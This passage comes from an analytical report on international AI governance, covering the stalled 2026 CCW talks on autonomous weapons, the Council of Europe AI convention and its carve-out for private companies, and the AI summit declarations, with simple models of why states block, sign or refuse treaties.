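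The most important change was that the United States, which supported the resolution in 2023 and 2024, opposed it in 2025. It also reversed itself on a separate 2025 resolution about military AI, voting no along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection to an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, a complaint the administration makes about AI agreements in general. China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolutions of 2023 and 2024.

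Large majorities like these are weak evidence of who would join a treaty. The United States could vote yes in 2024 while opposing binding rules, because the resolution did not commit it to any. The 2025 text only called on the CCW's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". Fewer countries support more demanding steps. By August 2026 some 130 countries had expressed support for a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), but in September Human Rights Watch counted only 76 that backed moving to negotiations. Seventy of these belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties.

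The states that abstained in 2024 included Ukraine and four countries that announced four months later that they wanted to leave the landmine treaty: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably start without most of the states that expect to fight Russia.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and stalled almost immediately. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, who include campaigners and the Red Cross.

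Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. None of the seven has a leading AI company or a leading arms industry to protect. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. That count includes governments that had promised nothing, so the number that would ratify a strict protocol is surely lower.

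*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Its publisher, Lex International, is an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The proposal at the start of the week was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening every operative part of the text was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another passage now suggested that the result would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

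On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to understand the term, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Russia's head of delegation reportedly told colleagues that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind.

The majority then made one concession after another. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then one with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption. At about two in the morning, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer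 included "prohibitions and restrictions".

The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. States will not decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the group has a text.

The mandate requires members to agree unanimously on the contents of the text and then again on its legal form. A government that dislikes binding rules can therefore help write the text for two years, weaken it, and still refuse to make it legally binding. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled from the start that the result would be a treaty, leaving only its contents to negotiate.

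### What the objectors and their critics argued

The United States had set out its reasons in a working paper of 4 November, quoted at length in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It held that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons and that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate. It argued that autonomous functions, used well, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that a ban might hamper this. It also argued that states can adopt and update voluntary rules more quickly than a treaty, and that such rules avoid separate legal regimes for countries that ratify and countries that do not. It proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument.

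The argument about speed has some force, since a definition of autonomy written in 2026 could be out of date before enough states ratified it. But the CCW experts had already worked for a decade without producing detailed rules, even voluntary ones, and five more years would have been slower than the proposed treaty timetable. The claim about precision depends on the weapon and the setting. It supports permitting some systems, which the majority's approach of banning some weapons and regulating others would also do.

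Russia likewise argued that existing law was sufficient. Jurist reports that Russia cited one of its own earlier papers, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. This comes close to saying openly that compliance would harm those interests too much.

Neither government got everything it wanted. The United States asked for five years and a guarantee that the result would be non-binding. It got two years, and whether the result would be binding was left open. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* took some comfort from this, saying a protocol "remains a possibility".

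The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry defended the outcome as "a significant step forward". The ministry argued that members had agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, and that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible to obtain. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also praised the result but conceded that the glass might look half empty.

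The critics compared the outcome with what most states had asked for. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It renewed its call for binding rules the same weekend (ICRC, 2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and that Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, expected two more years of delay.

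Both sides describe the text accurately. The Swiss view is persuasive only if Russia and the United States might accept in 2028 what they refused in 2026, and neither government did anything in Geneva to suggest that it might.

### Why blocking can cost less than staying outside

Russia and the United States spent a week preventing other countries from writing a protocol, though they could have allowed it and then declined to join, as they did with landmines.

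A small extension of the participation condition helps to explain why. S is again the safety a state gets from other states' restraint. Let P be the price it pays for being an outsider once a treaty exists, and B the price of blocking the treaty. Measured against a world with no treaty and no quarrel over one, staying outside leaves the state with S − P. Blocking leaves it with −B, because there is then no restraint to benefit from. The state does better by blocking when

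P − B > S.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that S = 1, P = 3 and B = 1. The state ends up with −2 if it stays outside the treaty and −1 if it blocks it, so it blocks. If stigma were weaker and P were 1, staying outside would leave the state with 0, and it would do better to let the treaty go ahead and free-ride on it.

B is probably small in the CCW. A state that stays out of the landmine treaty appears on a list of non-members for as long as the treaty lasts, and campaigners can ask each new government why it hasn't joined. In the CCW, a state can block a treaty over a few nights of closed negotiations. If it succeeds, there is no treaty and therefore no list of non-members, and the state has joined the consensus on a document that the conference president welcomes.

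Blame for the weak outcome was also spread across several states. Reuters' report in the Jerusalem Post attributed it to Russian opposition, the Swiss account that Ziegler reproduces singled out the United States, and Løvold's headline named both. Stop Killer Robots puts the number of opponents at about a dozen. Those that said little in Geneva got the same result as Russia without the publicity. This helps a government that dislikes a treaty but wants a good reputation among the states that support it.

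S was probably small as well. Russia would gain little safety from Austria, Brazil or New Zealand giving up autonomous weapons. It would gain a lot from Poland and Finland doing so, but Poland had abstained even on a non-binding resolution. Both countries had also just left the landmine treaty to have more weapons available against Russia.

P is harder to estimate. The American complaint about separate legal regimes suggests that the government expected a treaty among its allies to do it some harm, perhaps because a ban on assisting others would complicate joint operations, as the landmine ban did. But the two governments' behaviour would make sense even if they expected little stigma, since blocking did them so little harm. The criticism came mostly from campaigners, academics and humanitarian organisations, who have no trade or military help to withhold.

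### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They have several ways to do it.

One route begins inside the convention. Article 8 lets any member propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of members agrees, meaning at least 65 states, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every country. The 70 members that backed negotiations in September would be enough. However, the conference must adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the CCW itself, which was by consensus. The objectors could no longer prevent negotiations from starting, but they would have a strong claim to a veto at the end.

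States can avoid a veto by taking a treaty to the UN General Assembly, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty in March 2013, so its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020, and the United States signed but never ratified it. A group of states could also hold its own negotiations, as Canada did on landmines, and admit only governments that accept the aim.

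The case for keeping the talks in the CCW is that a treaty without the main military powers would leave the most capable weapons alone. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the CCW's 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind soldiers, so the forum can bring them all in. But they agreed to that ban before any army had fielded such lasers widely, and they could do without them. Autonomous drones are already in limited use in Ukraine, and armies are investing heavily in more of them, so complying with a ban would mean giving up far more, and the sacrifice grows each year that talks continue. An agreement that every CCW member would accept is probably close to the voluntary rules that the United States proposed.

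A treaty written elsewhere could be strict, but it would depend on stigma, and autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise than mines. Landmines and the injuries they cause are easy to recognise. An autonomous drone may look identical to one that a soldier steers, and the only difference may be a software setting that only the operator can check. A state outside the treaty could therefore deny having used one, and members would have trouble proving their own compliance to each other.

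Even so, leaving the CCW would weaken the objectors' incentive to block, because blocking helps them only while it prevents a treaty. If Russia and the United States came to believe that seventy or a hundred states would write one regardless, blocking would no longer keep them from being outsiders, and they would have a reason to bargain over the text. The United States did that in 1997, when it went to Oslo to ask for exceptions to a landmine ban it could no longer stop. States can pursue both approaches by preparing a treaty elsewhere while the expert group meets. Their threat to leave would be most credible before the group's mandate runs out in 2028, and they would need a government willing to host the negotiations and set a date, as Canada did for landmines.

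## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, in 2024, after the countries negotiating it accepted the main US demand. It had not signed the 1997 landmine treaty, whose negotiators rejected the exceptions it asked for. No state, including the United States, has ratified the AI convention.

The convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is in use. The Council of Europe, which produced it, is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. The Council is separate from the EU, though its members include all 27 EU countries as well as Britain, Norway, Turkey and others.

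A committee of the members negotiated the text between 2022 and March 2024. The EU took part, as did eleven states from outside the Council, which had no vote: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Even so, Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, concludes from seven interviews, mostly with participants, that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. China, India and Russia were absent. The Council had expelled Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

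### What members must do

The committee wrote a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad principles and lets each state decide how to carry them out. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice to a 2020 feasibility study, which argued that detailed rules for AI would be premature and that more states would accept general ones.

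The convention requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must have AI systems assessed for risks to these values and, where appropriate, tested before first use. If an AI system helps to refuse someone a welfare benefit, for example, that person must be able to learn enough about the decision to contest it and must have somewhere to complain. Each party must also have an independent oversight body and must report on its progress within two years of joining.

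The words "or maintain" mean that a country whose laws already do these things does not have to pass new ones. The treaty creates no new human rights. It also largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, so it would do little to restrain a company training a dangerous model.

### The dispute over private companies

Stoyanova compared the published versions of the convention and found that the first draft, from June 2022, covered AI activities "undertaken by public or private actors". It also gave people a right to human review of AI decisions. The July 2023 draft removed that right and no longer regulated companies directly.

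The United States would accept binding rules only on governments' own use of AI. Hoxtell attributes this to the limits of American law at the time. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies, so American negotiators had little authority to make promises about private firms. They did accept rules for companies working on behalf of public agencies, which the government could already regulate.

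Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom sided with the United States. In January 2024 the five countries threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, and the talks stalled, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). They wanted the treaty to cover companies only if a government opted in, while the European Commission wanted companies covered unless a government opted out. Either rule would have let the United States exempt its companies, but the Commission's would have required it to do so openly, in a human rights treaty.

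The EU gave way, which The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* attributes to the risk that the United States would leave the talks. The EU also had little to lose, because its own binding AI law already covered companies in its market. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries thought that wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text.

Under Article 3, the final treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each member "shall address risks and impacts" and must declare how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), these may include "administrative and voluntary measures" and need not involve legislation. A government could probably comply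 by promoting an industry code of conduct.

When it signed, Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose instead to take "other appropriate measures". The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have not yet made a declaration and do not have to until they ratify.

### The national security exemption

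The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, while the EU wanted it exempted. Hoxtell reports that American officials argued democracies should not cite security to excuse themselves from their own standards. They also thought that covering security would keep out governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, unless those governments accepted limits on their security services.

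The second argument is weaker than it looks, because members can also keep China out through the treaty's rules on joining. A state that neither belongs to the Council nor helped negotiate the text can join only by invitation, which requires the consent of every existing member.

EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had insisted on exempting it from the EU's AI law. They gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the United States eventually accepted this. Under Article 3, a member "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. A separate clause leaves out national defence altogether. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake.

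These accounts of who wanted what depend on interviews and leaks. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat about the negotiating documents and learned that the states' positions are not public.

### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Twenty states and the EU had signed it by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

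| Year of signature | Council of Europe members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States |
| 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine | Canada, Japan, Uruguay |
| 2026 | Albania, Armenia, North Macedonia | none |

Canada had helped negotiate the treaty and consulted its public, but it had not signed by December 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *The first international treaty on AI governance*). It signed two months later. Six of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the treaty, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed.

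Only the EU has ratified the treaty, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if the four remaining ratifications had arrived the day after the October list, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

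### What the United States has lost

The United States remains a signatory to the convention, and Overheid.nl lists neither an American ratification nor a renunciation. Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. Trump has also rescinded the executive order on which Biden's negotiators based their position.

Countries that have not ratified the treaty have faced no visible material consequences, and the treaty provides for none. It contains no trade measures against non-parties. Article 25 even encourages parties to help non-parties follow the treaty's rules and to include them in exchanges of information. Every country, including those that have not signed, can use the Council's main practical aid, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights.

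Members get a seat at the Conference of the Parties, which will interpret the treaty and discuss changes to it. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year after the treaty enters into force, so the first states to ratify will have the most influence over how it works. The United States may lose some of that influence, but the conference doesn't exist yet.

A diplomatic cost is harder to rule out. Some European governments may trust American negotiators less because they made a concession and the United States still didn't ratify, and they would be unlikely to say so publicly. But Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway haven't ratified either, so they have little standing to complain. Hoxtell expects the American absence to make the treaty less likely to spread, but identifies no harm to the United States.

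There is little sign that failing to ratify the treaty carries a domestic cost for the United States. American companies expected no new rules from it, so they have no reason to press for ratification, and their representatives largely stopped attending the plenary meetings after the July 2023 draft. Campaigners might have pressed for ratification, but they had spent two years arguing that the text was too weak.

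### Whether the concession was a mistake

Before the treaty opened for signature, critics were already predicting that the United States would not ratify it. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, wrote in March that year that it was difficult to imagine the US Senate approving any major new human rights treaty. The negotiators had softened the text to accommodate the United States, which probably could not ratify it. Lamont also quotes a widely endorsed open letter warning that a treaty that exempted national security and did not address companies would offer "little meaningful protection".

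The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had always wanted the treaty to cover companies. PACE welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI* that the treaty was not especially binding.

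The critics are right that the Americans got their way on companies, but the concession also won the signatures of Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan, which had also threatened not to join. The United States is not to blame for the national security exemption, which it opposed. A stricter treaty without these five countries would have applied mainly to the EU, whose companies already faced stricter rules at home, and to some of its neighbours.

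Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, defended the treaty by arguing that AI rules had to be binding but leave states room to adapt them to their own law. Other defenders expect the treaty to grow stricter. The explanatory report anticipates that governments that start with voluntary measures for companies will change their approach as their own regulation develops. Governments can amend their declarations at any time, and the preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues.

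The treaty would be difficult to tighten because an amendment takes effect only after every member has accepted it. Each new member is therefore another government that can block stricter rules. A government can also weaken its commitments on companies by making a new declaration, as long as it respects its existing human rights obligations.

Hoxtell sees a hopeful precedent in the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which began as a regional treaty and came to influence law around the world. Unlike the AI treaty, that convention gives governments a practical reason to join, because police in one member country can use it to request electronic evidence from another.

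Defenders also argue that a broad treaty sets a standard by which outsiders can be judged. It could help courts in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council treaties when it interprets the rights it enforces, and Stoyanova argues that this treaty's principles could guide it on AI. But the court has no jurisdiction over the United States or China. The treaty may have more influence on countries writing their first AI laws. Uruguay has signed, and Brazil, Ghana and South Korea are among those that have shown interest in becoming observers.

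### Why weaker duties did not bring ratification

The participation condition helps to explain why the United States signed but did not ratify. Besides the safety gained (G), the compliance cost (C) and the benefits and penalties tied to membership (X), ratification has a fixed cost, K, because a government must spend time and political support getting a treaty through its legislature. Suppose that negotiators dilute the text so that only a fraction s of the original duties remains, and that G and C shrink in proportion. The state then ratifies when

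s(G − C) + X ≥ K.

In the earlier invented example, G was 1 and C was 4. Without member benefits or penalties, X is zero, and the left side is −3 for the full text, −1.5 for half of it and −0.3 for a tenth. It reaches zero only when the treaty requires nothing, and zero is still less than K, so diluting the treaty can remove a reluctant government's loss but can't make ratification worthwhile.

Signing a treaty, unlike ratifying it, requires no vote in the legislature and does not bind the state to comply, so a small benefit is enough to justify signing. The Biden administration wanted the first binding AI treaty to suit American interests and to show democracies agreeing on responsible use of AI, partly to help in its rivalry with China. It got most of this by negotiating and signing.

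The result would change if the state received a benefit that stayed the same when the treaty's duties were reduced. If X were 1 and K were 0.5, the state would still reject a treaty with half of the original duties but would ratify one with a tenth of them. The ozone treaty's fund offered China and India such a benefit.

The Council's negotiators had no fund to attract countries and no trade measure to penalize those that stayed out. Weakening the treaty also reduced what a country could lose by not joining. A government is unlikely to face much criticism for rejecting rules that its companies could satisfy with voluntary measures, and it gives up little by missing meetings about them. The EU faced almost no new compliance costs when it ratified, because it will apply the treaty through a law it had already passed.

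## The AI summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

Governments and AI companies have met at four international summits since 2023, and each has ended with a non-binding declaration. The summits took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. A government could endorse any of the four texts without passing a law, so complying took almost no effort. The United States and Britain still refused to endorse the Paris text (a different document from the Paris Declaration of November 2026), but both endorsed the New Delhi text a year later.

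The summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, according to TIME, but later hosts preferred other subjects. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China | United Kingdom | Strongest commitment |
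|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Work together more closely on AI safety |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 | Yes | No | Yes | Create or expand AI safety institutes and link them in a network |
| Paris, 2025 | 57, later 61 | No | Yes | No | Start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep cooperating on voluntary initiatives |

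These counts exclude the EU, which endorsed all four texts. The first Paris figure comes from the list attached to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which has 58 state entries, two of them for Estonia. The later figure of 61 comes from Climate Action. China's absence from the Seoul text was probably not a refusal, because that declaration came from a leaders' session with few participants.

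The early declarations had some effect even though they were voluntary. After Bletchley, several governments, including the British and American ones, set up AI safety institutes to test models and study their risks. In Seoul, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments.

### The American refusal in Paris

The Paris statement listed priorities such as wider access to AI, environmental sustainability and the avoidance of concentrated markets, but it did not require any government to regulate companies. Its most definite promise, to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel, repeated one in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had adopted in 2024.

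Most of the wording was settled before the leaders arrived. The EU's member states had all voted for endorsement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The draft in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, is almost identical to the final text. One of the few changes replaced a sentence about mapping AI governance with a vaguer one that took note of discussions elsewhere. If the Americans or the British asked for larger changes in the last few days, they did not get them.

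Vice President JD Vance gave the American reasons in a speech at the summit. He argued that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that governments should put growth ahead of safety, according to OODA Loop's summary. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes that export cheap, subsidised technology. Most listeners would have taken this to mean China, which signed the statement.

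Vance's complaint about regulation fits European law better than the Paris declaration. According to the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, he argued that AI should be free of ideological bias and should not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reports that he called the declaration itself "authoritarian censorship", but this looks like a misreading.

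A later American speech better indicates which passages the administration disliked. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), head of the US delegation in New Delhi and director of the White House science office, criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and complained that the UN's dialogue on AI governance maintained an atmosphere of fear. The Paris statement had welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, mentioned gender equality and supported the UN dialogue. Washington probably objected to all three in 2025 too, although Vance did not go through the text clause by clause.

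### The British refusal

Britain gave a different explanation from the United States, which had complained about too much governance. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided some "harder questions" about national security, according to the German broadcaster DW. The government also said it would only ever sign what was in the national interest, eWeek reported.

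Britain's security complaint has some basis. The only AI risk the signatories specifically promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", and they did not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. If Britain meant military AI, however, its objection is harder to understand. A footnote limited the statement to civil uses "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain had hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second.

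The British government denied that it was following the United States. However, an unnamed Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had little choice but to do so, and that American companies might otherwise stop working with its AI Safety Institute. On this view, signing without the United States would have harmed Britain more than refusing did.

The statement required so little that a government could share much of Vance's view of regulation and still sign it. India, for example, co-chaired the summit and endorsed the statement, yet according to The Wire, S. Krishnan, the senior official at its technology ministry, told reporters in Paris that the focus had to be "primarily on innovation" and that regulation was secondary.

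### Reactions at home and abroad

Other leaders disagreed with Vance but accepted part of his position. President Macron defended regulation as necessary for trustworthy AI while promising to cut red tape. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised less bureaucracy and more investment. Neither announced consequences for the two governments that had refused to sign.

The refusal drew both criticism and support in Britain. The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that it could damage the country's credibility as a leader on safe AI, and Computer Weekly reported fears of a "race to the bottom" on regulation. But UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision as a chance to work more closely with the United States.

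There is little evidence of pressure from legislators. The Labour MP's comment was closer to an excuse for the government than an attack on it, and Gizmodo's scathing article on the American refusal cites no member of Congress who objected.

British critics do not appear to have changed the government's policy. Within days of the summit, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards risks with security implications. Britain endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, but that text contains less about safety and governance than the one Britain had refused, so the endorsement was not a concession to the critics.

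### What the two governments lost

Neither government was excluded from the summits. The United States sent a large delegation to New Delhi, where Kratsios addressed the other governments. The United States also signed a separate AI declaration with India, pledging an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Free Malaysia Today (2026) reported. Britain released a new edition of the International AI Safety Report before the summit, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the report, presented its findings there.

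The United States also kept its position in the international network of AI safety institutes. It renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but the centre still convened the network in March 2026, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

No available evidence links either refusal to a lost vote or a withdrawn invitation. Neither Brookings nor Singh and colleagues mention such a consequence, though neither was looking for one. The evidence rules out a large, visible diplomatic cost but not a small, unannounced one.

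The United States caused one of its own losses at the Paris summit. *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025) reports that the US government barred key AI policy staff from attending, including an official who had planned a panel there and had represented the country at earlier summits. The Americans who did attend held few bilateral meetings. Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, feared that allies would see this as isolationism.

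### How New Delhi got the American signature

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers of the New Delhi declaration. An earlier list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lacks Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. India delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures. The endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel.

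So many rivals could agree because the text commits them to almost nothing. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. In six places the signatories "take note" of an initiative, a phrase diplomats use to avoid approving or rejecting something. They promise to foster shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty".

Several things in the Paris statement have no counterpart in the New Delhi text:

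- the UN dialogue and scientific panel
- human rights and gender equality
- the warning about concentrated markets
- any use of the word "safety"

New Delhi's organisers had also planned an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. It became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The advisory firm notes that the text omits "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. It attributes the softening to external pressure but does not say who applied it.

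The United States may well have sought these changes, since they suited it, but it was not the only government with doubts. *How India's AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU was uneasy about implied commitments in the draft and thought India's proposed bodies would duplicate the UN's work. The EU planned to endorse the declaration without backing the new initiatives, partly to avoid friction with an important trading partner. India itself was more interested in discussing how to use AI than how to restrain it, so it may have been happy to drop some of this language.

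The main changes came before the summit. The revised draft of 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already uses the new name for the commons and matches the final text almost word for word. No public record shows which government asked for which change.

The American endorsement was awkward, even with a text this weak. The day before India published the list, Kratsios had told the summit that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and had advised governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that the endorsement proved the agenda was "AI-industry approved".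 Both readings are plausible, because a text with no obligations gives neither the administration nor the companies much to oppose.

Britain's endorsement is harder to explain by the wording. The New Delhi text recognises "the importance of security in AI systems", but it offers no more practical clarity on global governance than the Paris text did and barely answers the harder questions about national security. Either Britain cared less about these shortcomings than it had said, or it did not want to be almost the only major power not to endorse a declaration that the United States had joined.

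### Refusal as a bargaining tool

There is a strong case that governments lose almost nothing by such refusals. In the participation condition, the safety gained by endorsing a summit text and the burden of complying with it are both close to zero. The texts carry no trade measures, so a government that refuses loses only some goodwill, and it may accept that loss to please its supporters or avoid a phrase it dislikes.

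Refusing may even bring a benefit if the next host wants the missing signature. Let d be the goodwill a refusal costs, w the value to the state of getting a more agreeable text next time, and q the increase in the chance of getting it because the state refused. Refusal pays when

qw > d.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that d = 0.5 and w = 2. Refusing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a better text by more than 25 percentage points. The United States might manage that, because its companies build many of the strongest models and its endorsement gives a host prestige. Uruguay could not, since few hosts would rewrite a declaration to win its support. Refusing can therefore be a bargaining tool for a leading AI state but a small net loss for other states.

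Refusing to endorse declarations stops working if a government does it every time. Once hosts conclude that the government will refuse whatever they write, they have no reason to soften the text, and q falls to zero. The American endorsement in New Delhi at least gave future hosts reason to think that concessions could work.

### The cost of missing the drafting

Knight argues against staying away from AI talks because the governments that take part shape the rules, and a government that repeatedly misses talks loses its influence over them. She agrees with Vance that the United States should lead in AI and that strict foreign rules can hurt its companies. For that reason, she argues, American officials should help write other countries' rules and technical standards.

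This is more an argument for attending than for signing, because a delegation can negotiate for weeks, get some of what it wants and still refuse the result. Keeping experienced officials away from Paris probably reduced US influence more than withholding the US signature did. A government loses little by having less influence over a nonbinding summit text, but it can lose a great deal if the text sets rules that companies must obey to sell in a large market. Knight's main example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is of the second kind and was still in draft when she wrote.

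Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, extends the argument to poorer countries. In January she warned that the United States risked being excluded from the frameworks through which most of the world's population will learn to use and govern AI. These frameworks include training for researchers and regulators, shared computing power and help with writing laws. She argues that whoever provides this help will influence the standards the recipients adopt.

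More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building, and China's workshops in Shanghai and Beijing have drawn participants from over 40. Nigeria's government has said it supports Chinese governance initiatives. Meanwhile, the United States has closed its main aid agency, USAID. AI Connect, a State Department training programme, has held no events since November 2024. Okolo contrasts about $48 million in announced American funding with €500.5 million for the EU's Africa Initiative, although the European programme pays for research well beyond AI.

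Her evidence shows that the United States has retreated and China has advanced, but no framework she describes excludes the United States yet. Most of the damage comes from cancelled programmes, which signing the Paris statement would not have saved. Some of China's gains also have commercial causes. For example, African researchers increasingly use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek because they cost less than American ones.

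A month after Okolo's article, Kratsios announced new American financing for AI exports and a Tech Corps of volunteers to help partner countries use the technology. Okolo had already argued that exports cannot replace local research and training, so these programmes address only part of her criticism. They suggest that a government with technology to offer can resume AI cooperation after neglecting it. The longer it waits, the more laws and training schemes will already be in place, but its potential partners have reason to remain open to working with it. Okolo notes that Malaysia has expressed interest in working with both the United States and China.

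## The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration of autumn 2026

The United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which required almost nothing of them. Seven months later, a group of middle powers published firmer demands without waiting for either country.

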